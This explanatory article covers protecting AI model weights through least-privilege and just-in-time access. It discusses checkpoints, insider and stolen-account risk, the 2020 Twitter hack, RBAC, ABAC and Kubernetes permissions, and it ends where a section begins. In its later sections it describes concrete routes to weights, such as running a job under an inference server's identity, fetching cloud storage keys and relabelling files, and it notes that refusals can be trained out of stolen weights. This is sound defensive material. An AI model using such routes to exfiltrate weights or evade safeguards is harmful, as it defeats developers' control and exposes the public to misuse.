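# Least-privilege and just-in-time access to AI model weights and sensitive systems

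## What model weights are and who handles them

Least privilege is a computer security rule that gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. Just-in-time access is one way to apply the rule. It replaces permanent permissions with temporary ones that users request when they need them and that expire automatically. AI developers use both ideas to protect their most sensitive systems, especially their model weights.

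Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Deciding who may open them is therefore unusually important, but it is also difficult because many people and programs have some reason to use them.

### Numbers in a file

A language model predicts the next word of a text by turning the text into numbers and combining them with billions or trillions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the model on a great deal of text, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The abilities the model gains are stored only in the weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024)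 describes weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files".

Weight files are large but manageable. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's description page, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot rounds the weights to four bits, or half a byte, each, which would total 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The format's overhead and some less heavily rounded parts presumably account for the difference. A one-gigabit-per-second office connection could transfer the files in about three and a half hours, and they would fit on a portable drive.

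Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. The research organisation RAND (2024), in its report on securing weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a competent engineer might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

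The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Prompt filters, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close a customer's account all stop applying once somebody else runs the files. A model's training to refuse certain requests does travel with the weights, but a person who has the files can train away its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such safeguards relatively easy to remove. A developer also can't cancel a copied file as it could a stolen password, and the paper treats the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible.

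Once a model's weights are out, others can run it without the original developer. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, he noted that seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights deliberately, but the technical steps for running a stolen model would be much the same. The hardware needed is substantial but commercially available.

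### The life of a weight file

The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so a training job spreads them over hundreds or thousands of processors, each holding a slice in memory. Because machines in a cluster that size fail often, the job regularly writes to disk a checkpoint containing everything it needs to resume training.

A checkpoint holds more than the weights. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe the training software of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and report that a checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB. The weights alone, at four bytes each, would take about 621 GiB. The other two thirds come from the optimiser, which decides how far to shift each weight and keeps two running averages for every weight. These averages are useful for continuing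 the training but aren't needed to run the model.

How many checkpoints a run produces depends on how often machines break. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the training of the trillion-parameter open model Ling-1T, works this out with a short formula. Let each save cost C minutes of training time, let F be the number of breakdowns a day, and let s be the number of minutes between saves. A day has 1,440 minutes, so saving costs 1440C/s minutes a day. Each breakdown loses half an interval of work on average, which adds Fs/2. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, at

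s = √(2880C/F).

Ling-1T's developers saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, or thirty times a day. The formula gives this interval if, for instance, the cluster breaks down once a day and each save takes 48 seconds. How often a new copy of the model appears depends on how often the hardware fails, not on secrecy. If Ling-1T's checkpoints had the same make-up as Olmo-core's, each would be about 12 terabytes. That is a good reason to delete most of them, so a clean-up program also needs permission to list and delete weight files.

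At this stage, the people who handle the files are the researchers who launch and watch the run, the engineers who maintain the cluster, and the storage administrators. The programs that handle the files are the training job, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and any tools that copy, back up or delete checkpoints.

The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Several teams may work from the same checkpoint, each producing new versions. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes one such run, which used reinforcement learning (training by reward). The run saved a full checkpoint of 923 GB for resuming and, separately, about 225 GB of weights for serving and evaluation. It wrote the full checkpoint to the training machine's own disk instead of the shared file system. This was a sensible way to save time, but it put a complete copy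 where the shared system's permissions do not apply. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the known routes to stealing weights.

Evaluation teams then test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous. They mostly need answers to prompts, so the server that loads the model handles the weight files for them. Interpretability researchers study the calculation inside the model to find out how it reaches its answers. They record intermediate results and often alter the weights to see what changes, so they are probably the hardest of these groups to serve through a narrow interface.

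When the model goes on sale, a deployment program copies the weights to inference servers, the machines that answer customers' requests, often in many data centres at once. Performance engineers convert the files into faster formats, and on-call engineers log in when something fails. OpenAI argues that weights differ from other valuable secrets because they need to be online. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding can keep the keys on an offline device, but a company cannot sell access to a model kept offline or train it further.

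Many of these servers belong to somebody else. OpenAI, for example, built its research environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The cloud company's engineers and the technicians who replace broken parts therefore work close to the weights. OpenAI wants technical barriers against both groups, and against outsiders who steal or buy their credentials. For data centres it plans with foreign governments, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval.

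### Four kinds of access

People who say that somebody "has access to the model" may mean any of four things, with very different consequences.

Raw weight access is the ability to open or copy the weight files. Stealing weights ultimately requires this access. According to RAND, most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, which is the main reason to think a developer could restrict raw access without stopping work.

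Anyone who can run code on a machine that holds the weights can often read them too, because an inference server must have the weights in usable form to work. An engineer who can start programs on that server with sufficient rights can use one to read the weights from memory or the local disk, even without permission to open the files in the storage system. Only a further barrier, such as a limit on outgoing data, then prevents the engineer from taking a copy out.

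Changing the rules means deciding who gets the other kinds of access. An administrator who has no permission to read the weights may be able to grant it to herself. Engineers who can edit the code that configures the infrastructure have a similar but less visible power. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes limiting this power by restricting who can start the programs that build and change its infrastructure, and by requiring several people to approve code before it takes effect. A developer that counts only the people who can read the weights today will miss those who could grant that access to themselves or others.

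Customers send prompts and get text back, but they have no access to the weight files. A customer can collect many answers and train a model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation, but the result is a different model.

News reports do not always distinguish between prompting a model and reading its weights. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they belonged to a private online forum and found the model by combining details from another company's data breach with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the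 contractor's environment. The article describes only use of the model and does not suggest that anybody copied its weights. A developer can end that sort of misuse by cancelling the credentials.

### Identity and permission

Each of these kinds of access depends on two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, for example with a password, security key or fingerprint. Authorisation establishes what that person may do. When an engineer signs in, the company's identity system confirms that she is who she claims to be. When she then tries to open a folder of checkpoints, the storage system checks whether she has permission to read it. OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID for identity and an internal service called AccessManager for permission requests.

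Least privilege concerns authorisation. It does its work when authentication has already gone wrong, or when authentication has correctly identified somebody who means harm.

### The dishonest employee and the stolen account

OpenAI says it limits access in this way because of the risk of unauthorised access by insiders and of employees' accounts being compromised. An insider here is anyone with legitimate access to the systems, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes contractors as well as employees.

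A recent criminal case shows what a dishonest insider might do, though it does not involve weights and the charge remains unproven. The US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that an OpenAI engineer, employed since July 2025, had allegedly hidden a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

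An attacker with a stolen account can misuse an employee's access even if the employee is loyal. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, malware hidden in a popular open-source library infected two employees' computers. The intruders then got into a limited set of internal code repositories that those employees could access and took some credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, and it does not suggest that either employee did anything wrong. Because the intruders appeared to be authorised staff, the two employees' permissions determined how far the intrusion could reach.

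Public sources do not clearly show whether weights have ever gone missing by either route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible if a leak by someone who had legitimately received a copy does not count as theft. Companies also have little reason to publicise such losses and may not notice them.

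A company can reduce the danger of dishonest employees by choosing and vetting its staff carefully. Vetting does nothing against malware, and so the number of people with access matters even if every one of them is trustworthy. Let p be the chance that an attacker takes over any given account within a year, and n the number of accounts that can read the weights. If the takeovers are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

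1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is half a percent, an invented figure, the chance is about 5% a year with ten accounts, 39% with a hundred, and over 99% with a thousand.

Real account takeovers are not independent, as the two infections from one library show, and attackers choose their targets instead of trying accounts at random. An intruder with a stolen account still has to find the files and move terabytes out unnoticed. So the percentages are poor estimates of the risk of theft. But more accounts do mean more ways in, and a developer that cuts the list from a hundred people to ten removes ninety of those ways in without having to suspect anyone.

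## The principle of least privilege

The principle of least privilege dates from the 1970s, when engineers were working out how to let many people safely share one computer. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it its best-known wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also defined a permission as one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it, and a person may need one without the other.

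Saltzer had already discussed the rule in an informal note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), which credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Multics was an operating system that many users shared, and its most trusted programs ran in a protected core called ring zero. Any ring-zero program that used pointers, which are variables holding memory addresses, could reach any data in the core. To certify that one of these programs worked correctly, a checker had to inspect all the others too, even if none of them ever interfered. An unused privilege still creates work, because somebody has to rule out its misuse. Similarly, a developer that suspects a leak of its weights must consider every account that could have read the files, including those whose owners never opened them.

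The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the version of the rule that government agencies use. Control AC-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". NIST revised parts of the document in August 2025 but did not change AC-6.

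NIST adds ten more specific requirements, several of which bear directly on weights. Some require administrators to use an ordinary account for non-administrative work, systems to log each use of a privileged function, and managers to review privileges periodically and remove those that people no longer need. Another stops chosen software from running with more privilege than the person who launched it. Otherwise, a researcher who can't open a checkpoint might get its contents by running a conversion tool that can. A further one denies privileged access to people outside the organisation, though NIST counts contractors and guest researchers as insiders.

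NIST (2026) applied AC-6 to predictive AI in a discussion draft, which asks organisations to set minimum access rights for models and pipelines as well as for users and services. NIST plans a companion document for AI developers, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.)

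AC-6 limits access to what people need for their "assigned" tasks, but NIST lets the organisation decide what those tasks are, who holds privileged accounts and how often to review them. If a company assigns a thousand people work that involves reading weights, it can give them all access and still comply. The rule then removes permissions that nobody needs. Cutting the number of people with access from a thousand to ten usually means changing the work so that fewer people need the files, and AC-6 alone gives no reason to do that.

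### Need-to-know, separation of duties and zero trust

Need-to-know is the military rule that people see secret information only if their work requires it. Saltzer and Schroeder treat it as an example of least privilege, which is broader because it covers every action on a system, not only reading secrets. For example, a program that deletes old checkpoints has to list and delete weight files but never has to read them. Need-to-know doesn't cover deletion, because deleting a file reveals nothing. Least privilege limits the program to listing and deleting, so an intruder who hijacked it could destroy checkpoints but couldn't steal them.

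Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive process among several people so that none of them can abuse it alone. NIST covers it in a separate control, AC-5, and recommends that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. Suppose an administrator's job is to decide who may open the checkpoint store and to maintain the log of who opened it. She has no more privilege than her job needs, yet she could let herself in and erase the entry. Separation of duties puts somebody else in charge of the log. Second-person approval applies the same idea to a single request.

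A zero-trust system verifies the user, and usually the device, on every request, even when the request comes from inside the company's network. When a researcher asks for a checkpoint from her office desk, the storage system checks her as strictly as if she were in a café abroad. This stops an intruder who has only gotten onto the network, but it doesn't shorten the list of people who may have the checkpoint. If all of a company's thousand employees are on that list, an intruder who controls any one of their accounts and laptops will pass the check.

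### The argument for fewer holders

The case for a short list of people with raw weight access has three premises:

1. Each holder is a route to the weights.
2. The routes add up.
3. Removing a holder removes the route and doesn't merely shift it somewhere else.

Each person with access is a possible route for theft, since any of them could steal what they can reach or lose control of their account. The potential loss is limited by what their permissions cover. Someone who can read only one abandoned checkpoint puts that checkpoint at risk, but not the company's best model.

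Each additional route raises the risk because an attacker needs only one. If every account has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the formula from the previous section gives about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one of 200 accounts is compromised that year, and about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) for ten accounts.

Removing a few people from a long access list does little to lower the chance that at least one account is stolen. Removing ten from a list of 200 lowers it from 87% to 85%, while removing ten from a list of 20 lowers it from 18% to 10%. If one stolen account is enough to lose the weights, a developer with hundreds of people on its list gets most of the benefit only by cutting the list drastically.

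The 1% figure is invented, and the formula assumes that accounts are independent and equally exposed. The table gives the yearly chance of at least one compromise under other invented assumptions, except in the last row, which gives the chance of a theft.

| Assumption | 200 holders | 10 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent compromises, 1% for each account | 87% | 10% |
| Half of each account's risk comes from a single event that hits every account | 63% | 5% |
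| Ten administrators at 5% each, the other 190 holders at 0.1% each | 50% | 40% |
| Independent compromises at 1%, but only one in ten leads to stolen weights | 18% | 1% |

In the extreme case, where one event takes over every account or none, the chance of a takeover is 1% for either list, so cutting the number of holders doesn't help. If the ten people left on the list are the administrators attackers most want, removing the other 190 lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%.

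The last row accounts for the barriers between a stolen account and a stolen file, such as limits on outgoing data. These barriers make theft much less likely for both lists, but the longer list is now about eighteen times as risky as the shorter one, compared with nine times in the top row.

### Whether the route disappears or moves

The most questionable premise of least privilege is that taking away a person's access removes an attacker's route to the weights. Suppose an AI developer takes raw access away from 190 researchers who still have experiments to run. An access service now opens the files for them, or an approver grants each of them access for an afternoon. Somebody has to administer that service and decide who may approve. An attacker who takes over the service or an administrator's account may reach every model the developer has, whereas a single researcher might have been able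 to read only one.

An access list can get shorter without reducing anyone's access. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "protection group" for an identity that several people can use. If a company moves 200 researchers onto one such identity, its list shrinks to one entry, but all 200 can still read the weights, and the company can no longer easily tell which of them did.

Defenders of a short list can reply that administrators could already grant themselves access before the cut, so the true number of people who could get access was 200 researchers plus the administrators. Removing researchers doesn't create the administrators' route, though it may lead attackers to concentrate on it.

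The access service may well give attackers a new route. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, there is an 85% chance that an attacker would have compromised at least one of the 190 removed accounts in that time. The change would raise the overall chance of a compromise only if the service were more likely than about 85% to be taken over within a year. For a company that goes from twenty holders to ten, that threshold is only about 10%, and a badly built service could exceed it. The service should meet a stricter threshold if it reaches every model, because its takeover would do more damage.

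A few critical parts are also easier to guard than hundreds of ordinary accounts. A company can give ten administrators dedicated laptops and have somebody read their logs, which would be impractical for 200 researchers. Compromising an approver who cannot read the weights is less useful to an attacker than compromising a holder, because the attacker still needs an account that can request access. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that removing a holder lowers the risk if whatever takes over the holder's work is harder to compromise than the accounts it replaces.

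### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

Twitter is a well-documented case of too many people having access to sensitive tools. Its staff used internal tools that could change a user's account settings and hand control of the account to somebody else. Two former employees told Reuters that more than a thousand employees and contractors had access to the tools earlier in 2020, according to Inquirer Technology's *More than 1,000 people at Twitter had ability to aid hack* (2020). Some of the contractors worked at the outsourcing company Cognizant, and Twitter declined to comment on the figure (Carrier Management, 2020). The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several cryptocurrency companies whose accounts hackers hijacked, investigated and also put the number at over 1,000.

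SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* describes the attack based on the regulator's report. On the afternoon of 14 July, attackers posing as Twitter's IT department phoned several employees about problems with the VPN, the software that connects remote staff to the company network, and directed them to a fake login page. Some employees reported the calls to Twitter's fraud team, but at least one believed the callers. That employee had no access to the account tools, but the attackers used the stolen credentials to explore the internal network and find out who did. The next day they targeted those people, including staff who handled sensitive legal requests.

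Four Twitter employees gave up their credentials, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020). Twitter required a second proof of identity at login, but the attackers typed the stolen passwords into the real site while their victims were still on a fake one, and some victims responded to the prompts that followed. The attackers targeted 130 accounts and changed the passwords of 45. They then posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Bill Gates and others, which brought in about $118,000. The operation took roughly 24 hours.

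The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. It concluded that Twitter lacked adequate access controls, identity management and security monitoring. The company also had no chief information security officer, according to Cooley.

Limits on permissions kept the first stolen account from reaching the tools, but the attackers only needed another round of deception to get past them. Over a thousand people had access, so the attackers could keep trying even when some refused or reported them to the fraud team. If access had been limited to ten people, a warning from one could have reached the other nine within minutes. It is unclear whether that would have stopped the attack, since the callers were persuasive and needed only one success.

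The permissions were also broad. Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues* quotes the regulator as saying that staff had the tools for duties such as account support, content review and responding to reports of rule violations. Those duties might justify each person's access under AC-6, but reviewing a reported post does not obviously require the power to change its author's email address, one of the settings the attackers used to take over accounts. Dividing the tools into narrower permissions might have helped as much as giving fewer people access.

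Immediately after the hack, Twitter further cut the number of employees with access, even though this slowed some jobs down. At least some of the access it had treated as necessary was therefore only a convenience.

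## Deciding who may do what: roles and attributes

A company that adopts least privilege has to choose how to record who may do what. The simplest way is to attach a list to each file naming the people who may open it. On many systems, whoever creates a file controls its list, so a researcher who saves a checkpoint can share it with a colleague without anyone's approval.

In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed that in most organisations permissions should follow from a person's job, and that people shouldn't be able to pass them on, because the organisation owns the information and the employees only work with it. In their example, a hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting her authorise a nurse to do the same.

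### Role-based access control

Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles and assign roles to people. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's version requires that a person use a role to act, that the organisation has authorised her for that role, and that the role allows the action. An action here means an operation tied to particular data, such as "read the unreleased model's checkpoints" rather than just "read".

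Under the last rule, a person can't do something unless her role allows it, but the system may still refuse her for other reasons. Ferraiolo and Kuhn mention a trainee supervisor who has the supervisor role but can use only part of it.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, expressed the idea in terms of sets. Let U be the users, R the roles and P the permissions. Two relations connect them:

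UA ⊆ U × R (which users have which roles)

PA ⊆ P × R (which roles carry which permissions)

If Ana is a pretrainer, the pair (Ana, pretrainer) is in UA. People never receive permissions directly. They also work in sessions, and in each session s a user switches on some or all of her roles. Her permissions in that session are

{p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s}.

Sessions help with least privilege because a researcher can leave her most powerful role switched off while she reads email, so an attacker who hijacks only that session doesn't get the role. In the basic model, though, users decide which roles to switch on, so an attacker who can log in as her can switch on all her roles.

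Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. If the project supervisor role is senior to the programmer role, supervisors get every permission that programmers have. This saves administrators repetition, but it can be a bad idea for weights. A head of research whose role sits above every team's could read every model, whether or not she needs to. Sandhu and colleagues suggest "private roles" for such cases, which hold permissions that the senior role doesn't inherit.

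Finally, an organisation can constrain the two relations. It can cap the number of people in a role, so an AI developer could limit a weight-reading role to ten members. It can also declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody holds both. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) generalises this to a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and no user may have n or more of them. For example, a company might let nobody hold three or more of the four roles in its purchasing process.

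A looser version lets a person hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session. Somebody could still submit a request in one session and approve it in the next. To stop that, the system has to compare the identities of the requester and the approver as well as their roles, a point Ferraiolo and Kuhn had already made about payments.

The 2001 proposal became an American industry standard in 2004, according to NIST.

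### Attribute-based access control

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the fixed link between a person and a permission with a rule that the system evaluates at each request. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, NIST's guide to the subject, list what goes into the decision:

- attributes of the subject, meaning the person or program that asks, such as her team
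- attributes of the object, such as which model a file belongs to
- the operation, such as reading or deleting
- conditions in the environment, such as the time or the current threat level

An attribute is a name with a value, like "team = interpretability". When a request arrives, the system looks up the attributes, applies the rules and either allows the operation or refuses it. RBAC is roughly the special case in which the subject's only relevant attribute is their role.

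The guide's own example is a rule that nurse practitioners in the cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires a new cardiology nurse, nobody has to edit the rule or the records. The same goes for new files. A training run that saves thirty checkpoints a day can label each one as it writes it, and the right people can read it immediately. (A role can manage this too, if its permission covers a whole folder.)

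Attributes also allow narrower rules. Hu and colleagues start with "employees can read file X", then limit access to employees on project A, and then to those employees during office hours. To do this with roles alone, an administrator would need a separate role for each combination of conditions, which leads to "role explosion".

### Relationship-based access control

A third approach derives permissions from recorded links between people and things. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, Google's global authorisation system. Zanzibar stores each link as an object, a relation and a user, for instance "Ana is a viewer of folder F". The user can also be a group, and groups can contain other groups. Google's services then add general rules, such as that anybody who can view a folder can view the documents in it. To check whether Ana may open a document,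 Zanzibar follows the links from the document to the folder to the groups until it finds her or has no more links to follow. It stores more than two trillion access lists for services like Drive and YouTube. Zanzibar also has to avoid checking new content against outdated lists. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then adds a document, a check against a slightly old list could let Bob read it. Zanzibar prevents this by recording a timestamp with each version of the content and never using a list older than that. An AI developer needs the same guarantee when it removes someone from a project just before the next model checkpoint arrives.

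### One policy, written twice

Suppose an AI developer has two models, one released and one unreleased. Customers can send prompts to the released model, but the company keeps its weights private. Nobody outside the company can use the unreleased model. A hundred people work in four teams. The pretraining team builds the unreleased model, the serving team runs the released one, the evaluation team tests both through prompts, and the interpretability team studies the internals of both. All the numbers here are invented.

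As roles, the policy looks like this:

| Role | Members | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrainer | 40 | Read and write the unreleased model's weights |
| Interpretability, unreleased | 8 | Read the unreleased model's weights |
| Interpretability, released | 12 | Read the released model's weights |
| Serving engineer | 10 | Read the released model's weights |
| Evaluator | 30 | Send prompts to both models |

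So 48 people can read the unreleased weights and 22 can read the released ones.

To write the same policy with attributes, the company records each person's team and the model she is currently assigned to, and labels each weight file with its model. Person s may then read weight file o in circumstances e if and only if

team(s) ∈ {pretraining, interpretability, serving}, and
model(s) = model(o), and
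device(e) = company-managed.

Separate rules let pretrainers write weights and evaluators send prompts. The lists of readers are unchanged, at 48 and 22, but nobody can read weights from a personal laptop anymore.

The two versions give different results when someone changes projects, for example when one of the eight interpretability researchers on the unreleased model switches to a project on the released model.

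With role-based access, an administrator has to add the researcher to her new role and remove her from the old one. Ferraiolo and Kuhn say that this is easy, and it is, but the removal is more likely to be missed. The researcher can't start work without the new role, so she will ask for it until she gets it, perhaps through a request service like OpenAI's AccessManager, but nobody is waiting for the old role to be removed. If the administrator forgets to remove it, 48 people can still read the unreleased weights although only 47 need to.

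The company could make the two interpretability roles mutually exclusive, so that the system rejects the new role until somebody removes the old one. That works for this researcher, but it rules out a project that compares the two models.

When access depends on attributes, her manager changes her assigned model from "unreleased" to "released", and from her next request she can read the new files but not the old ones. This is an advantage over roles, because the edit that gives her the access she needs for her new work also ends her old access.

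A different problem arises if she needs another two weeks to finish her old experiments. The company could let the "model" attribute hold several values and add the new one next to the old, but then somebody has to remember to delete the old value, which is the same problem the company had with roles.

Attribute-based rules also let whoever edits the staff directory change who has access. A manager who tidies up project assignments might give ten people access to unreleased weights without knowing that the project field controls it. Hu and colleagues warn that an attribute system depends on many more sources of trust than a simple access list does, including everyone who issues attributes. They say, for instance, that only security staff should set clearances and that nobody should be able to change their own.

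Neither version does anything about a checkpoint that the researcher copied to another disk before she moved.

### Cloud storage and Kubernetes

Real systems mix these models. In Amazon's cloud storage, a policy is a set of statements, each of which allows or denies certain identities certain actions on certain files, sometimes under conditions. Companies usually attach these policies to roles, but a condition can also require a label on the person to match a label on the file, which is almost exactly the attribute rule above. A statement that denies access overrides any statement that allows it.

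That rule depends on accurate labels. A serving engineer who has permission to edit file labels can relabel an unreleased checkpoint as "released" and then read it. An administrator could easily grant that permission without much thought because it sounds like housekeeping. Hu and colleagues say that a requester must not be able to change an object's attributes to get a different decision.

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar trap. Its general-purpose Contributor role includes permission to manage a storage account but not to read the data in it. However, a contributor can fetch the account's master keys, and anyone with a key can read everything in the account unless an administrator has switched off access by key.

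Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines, has its own role-based access control (RBAC). A Kubernetes role lists actions, such as "create" or "get", and the kinds of resource they apply to, such as running jobs or stored passwords. A separate record, the binding, gives the role to people, groups or programs. Administrators can confine a role to one namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. The rules can only add permissions, so an administrator can't write one that covers "everyone in research except the evaluators".

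If model weights are in cloud storage, Kubernetes RBAC controls who may start a job, but the storage system controls what the job may read. Someone who shouldn't have the weights could therefore get them by starting a job that can read them, even if both systems enforce their rules correctly.

### Permissions that amount to reading weights

Google's slides on Zanzibar (2019) give "Can Bob create a VM under Cloud project Z?" as an example of a permission check. A VM is a virtual machine, in effect a rented computer. The check determines whether Bob may create the VM, but somebody also has to ask what it will be able to read once he controls it.

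An evaluator in the example has no permission to read weights, but she can start jobs in the namespace where the unreleased model's inference server runs, because that is convenient for testing. In Kubernetes, anyone who can start a job in a namespace can normally run it under any program identity there. She starts a job under the inference server's identity. The storage system treats the job's request as coming from the inference server, which is allowed to read the weights, so it returns them without any system having broken its rules.

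If all thirty evaluators can do this, 78 people can get at the unreleased weights instead of 48. The company can fix most of the problem by moving the inference server to its own namespace, where evaluators can't start jobs, and letting them only send it prompts. Some risk remains because Kubernetes may run jobs from both namespaces on the same machine, and a job that broke out of its container could attack the others there.

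Reading a job's secrets can have the same result. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets, and one of them may hold a key to the weight storage. Permission to "list" Secrets lets a user read their contents as well as their names. A stolen key may also work from outside the cluster, where Kubernetes can't restrict its use.

The most direct way to gain access is to edit a role. Sandhu and colleagues call the power to change roles and assignments an "administrative permission" and keep it separate from ordinary permissions. If the company also makes administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive, its security staff can decide who reads the weights but can't read them themselves. As Sandhu and colleagues point out, this breaks down if one person has two accounts, because an administrator can then grant access to their own second account. An administrator can also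 grant access to a willing colleague.

Platforms differ in how well they prevent people from giving themselves more access. By default, Kubernetes stops people from writing a role that contains permissions they don't have, unless an administrator has given them a special permission called "escalate". Amazon's cloud leaves it to customers to set such a limit. Without one, an engineer who can attach any policy to her own account can make herself an administrator.

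The formal models don't capture any of this because they treat permissions as separate symbols. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, "start a job in namespace N" and "read the unreleased weights" are two unrelated members of the permission set P. They acknowledge that constraints stop working when two permissions allow the same operation. Limiting the weight-reading role to ten members therefore does little to restrict access if fifty people can start jobs that read weights.

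A better count starts with the identities that can read the files directly, including programs. It then adds everyone who can act as one of those identities, or change the rules to become one, and repeats until the list stops growing. Suppose the company in the example also has five cluster administrators and three people who manage the groups in its staff directory, none of them already on the list. The count for the unreleased model is then 48 + 30 + 5 + 3 = 86. Moving the inference server would reduce it to 56, a larger reduction than the company could get by removing access for all eight interpretability researchers.

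### "Who can read this file?"

An auditor, or an investigator after a suspected theft, wants a list of the people who can read a file. Under RBAC this should be easy, because she can find the roles that can read the file and list their members.

In practice, an auditor may find it easy to look up a role's members or its permissions, but not both. Sandhu and colleagues say that in a true role system the two lookups should be about equally easy. In Unix, by contrast, finding out what a group can open generally means searching every file on the machine. Ferraiolo and colleagues require every RBAC system to show which users have which roles, but they left the equivalent lookup for permissions out of the core requirements because many well-accepted products didn't offer it. In Kubernetes, a role's members can be hard to look up. A binding may give the role to a group whose members are listed only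 in the company's staff directory, so the auditor has to combine records from two systems.

Under ABAC there may be no list of who can read an object. Hu and colleagues say that finding everyone who can may mean simulating a request from every known person, which they describe as a significant effort. They were writing for federal agencies that share files with one another and keep attributes in many places. An AI developer with a hundred staff and two models would need two hundred simulated requests, which a computer could run in well under a second. Even with thousands of staff, computing time wouldn't be a good reason to avoid using attributes to control access to weights.

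A more serious difficulty is that Ana's access to the file depends on which laptop she uses and on her current attributes in the directory. The auditor can list who could read the file from a managed laptop, but the list changes under other conditions. An investigator who wants to know who could have read it last March also needs the attribute values from that time, which the company has only if it kept a history.

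Zanzibar, Google's relationship-based system, has a function called Expand that starts from an object, follows its links and returns all the users and groups with access to it. Google built Expand partly so that its search results could leave out documents a user isn't allowed to see.

Roles are probably the best starting point for a developer's most valuable weights, because there are few models and few kinds of job, and the developer should be able to name everybody who has access. The developer can then add attribute conditions that can only deny access, for example to unmanaged laptops or to people whose assigned model doesn't match. This fits Ferraiolo and Kuhn's "only if" rule. Since the conditions can't let anybody new in, the role's membership list remains an upper limit on who can read the files directly, and an auditor can use it without simulating anything. A researcher also loses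 access as soon as her assignment changes, even if nobody removes her from the role.

The same design would be tiresome for a laboratory's thousands of datasets, logs and experiment results, where new files and new collaborators appear every day. Attributes suit these better, if somebody maintains the labels. Hu and colleagues caution that the cost of using attributes can exceed the benefit, and recommend starting with objects that the organisation has already defined and documented well. Relationships are a more natural fit for material such as research notes, where access mostly depends on who shares a folder with whom.

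## Time-limited access and emergency access

Roles and attributes determine who may read a file, but the permission usually stays on around the clock. In the last section's example, the eight interpretability researchers assigned to the unreleased model can read its weights at 4 a.m. on a Sunday, when none of them is working. Just-in-time access removes the permission when nobody is using it.

### How a grant works

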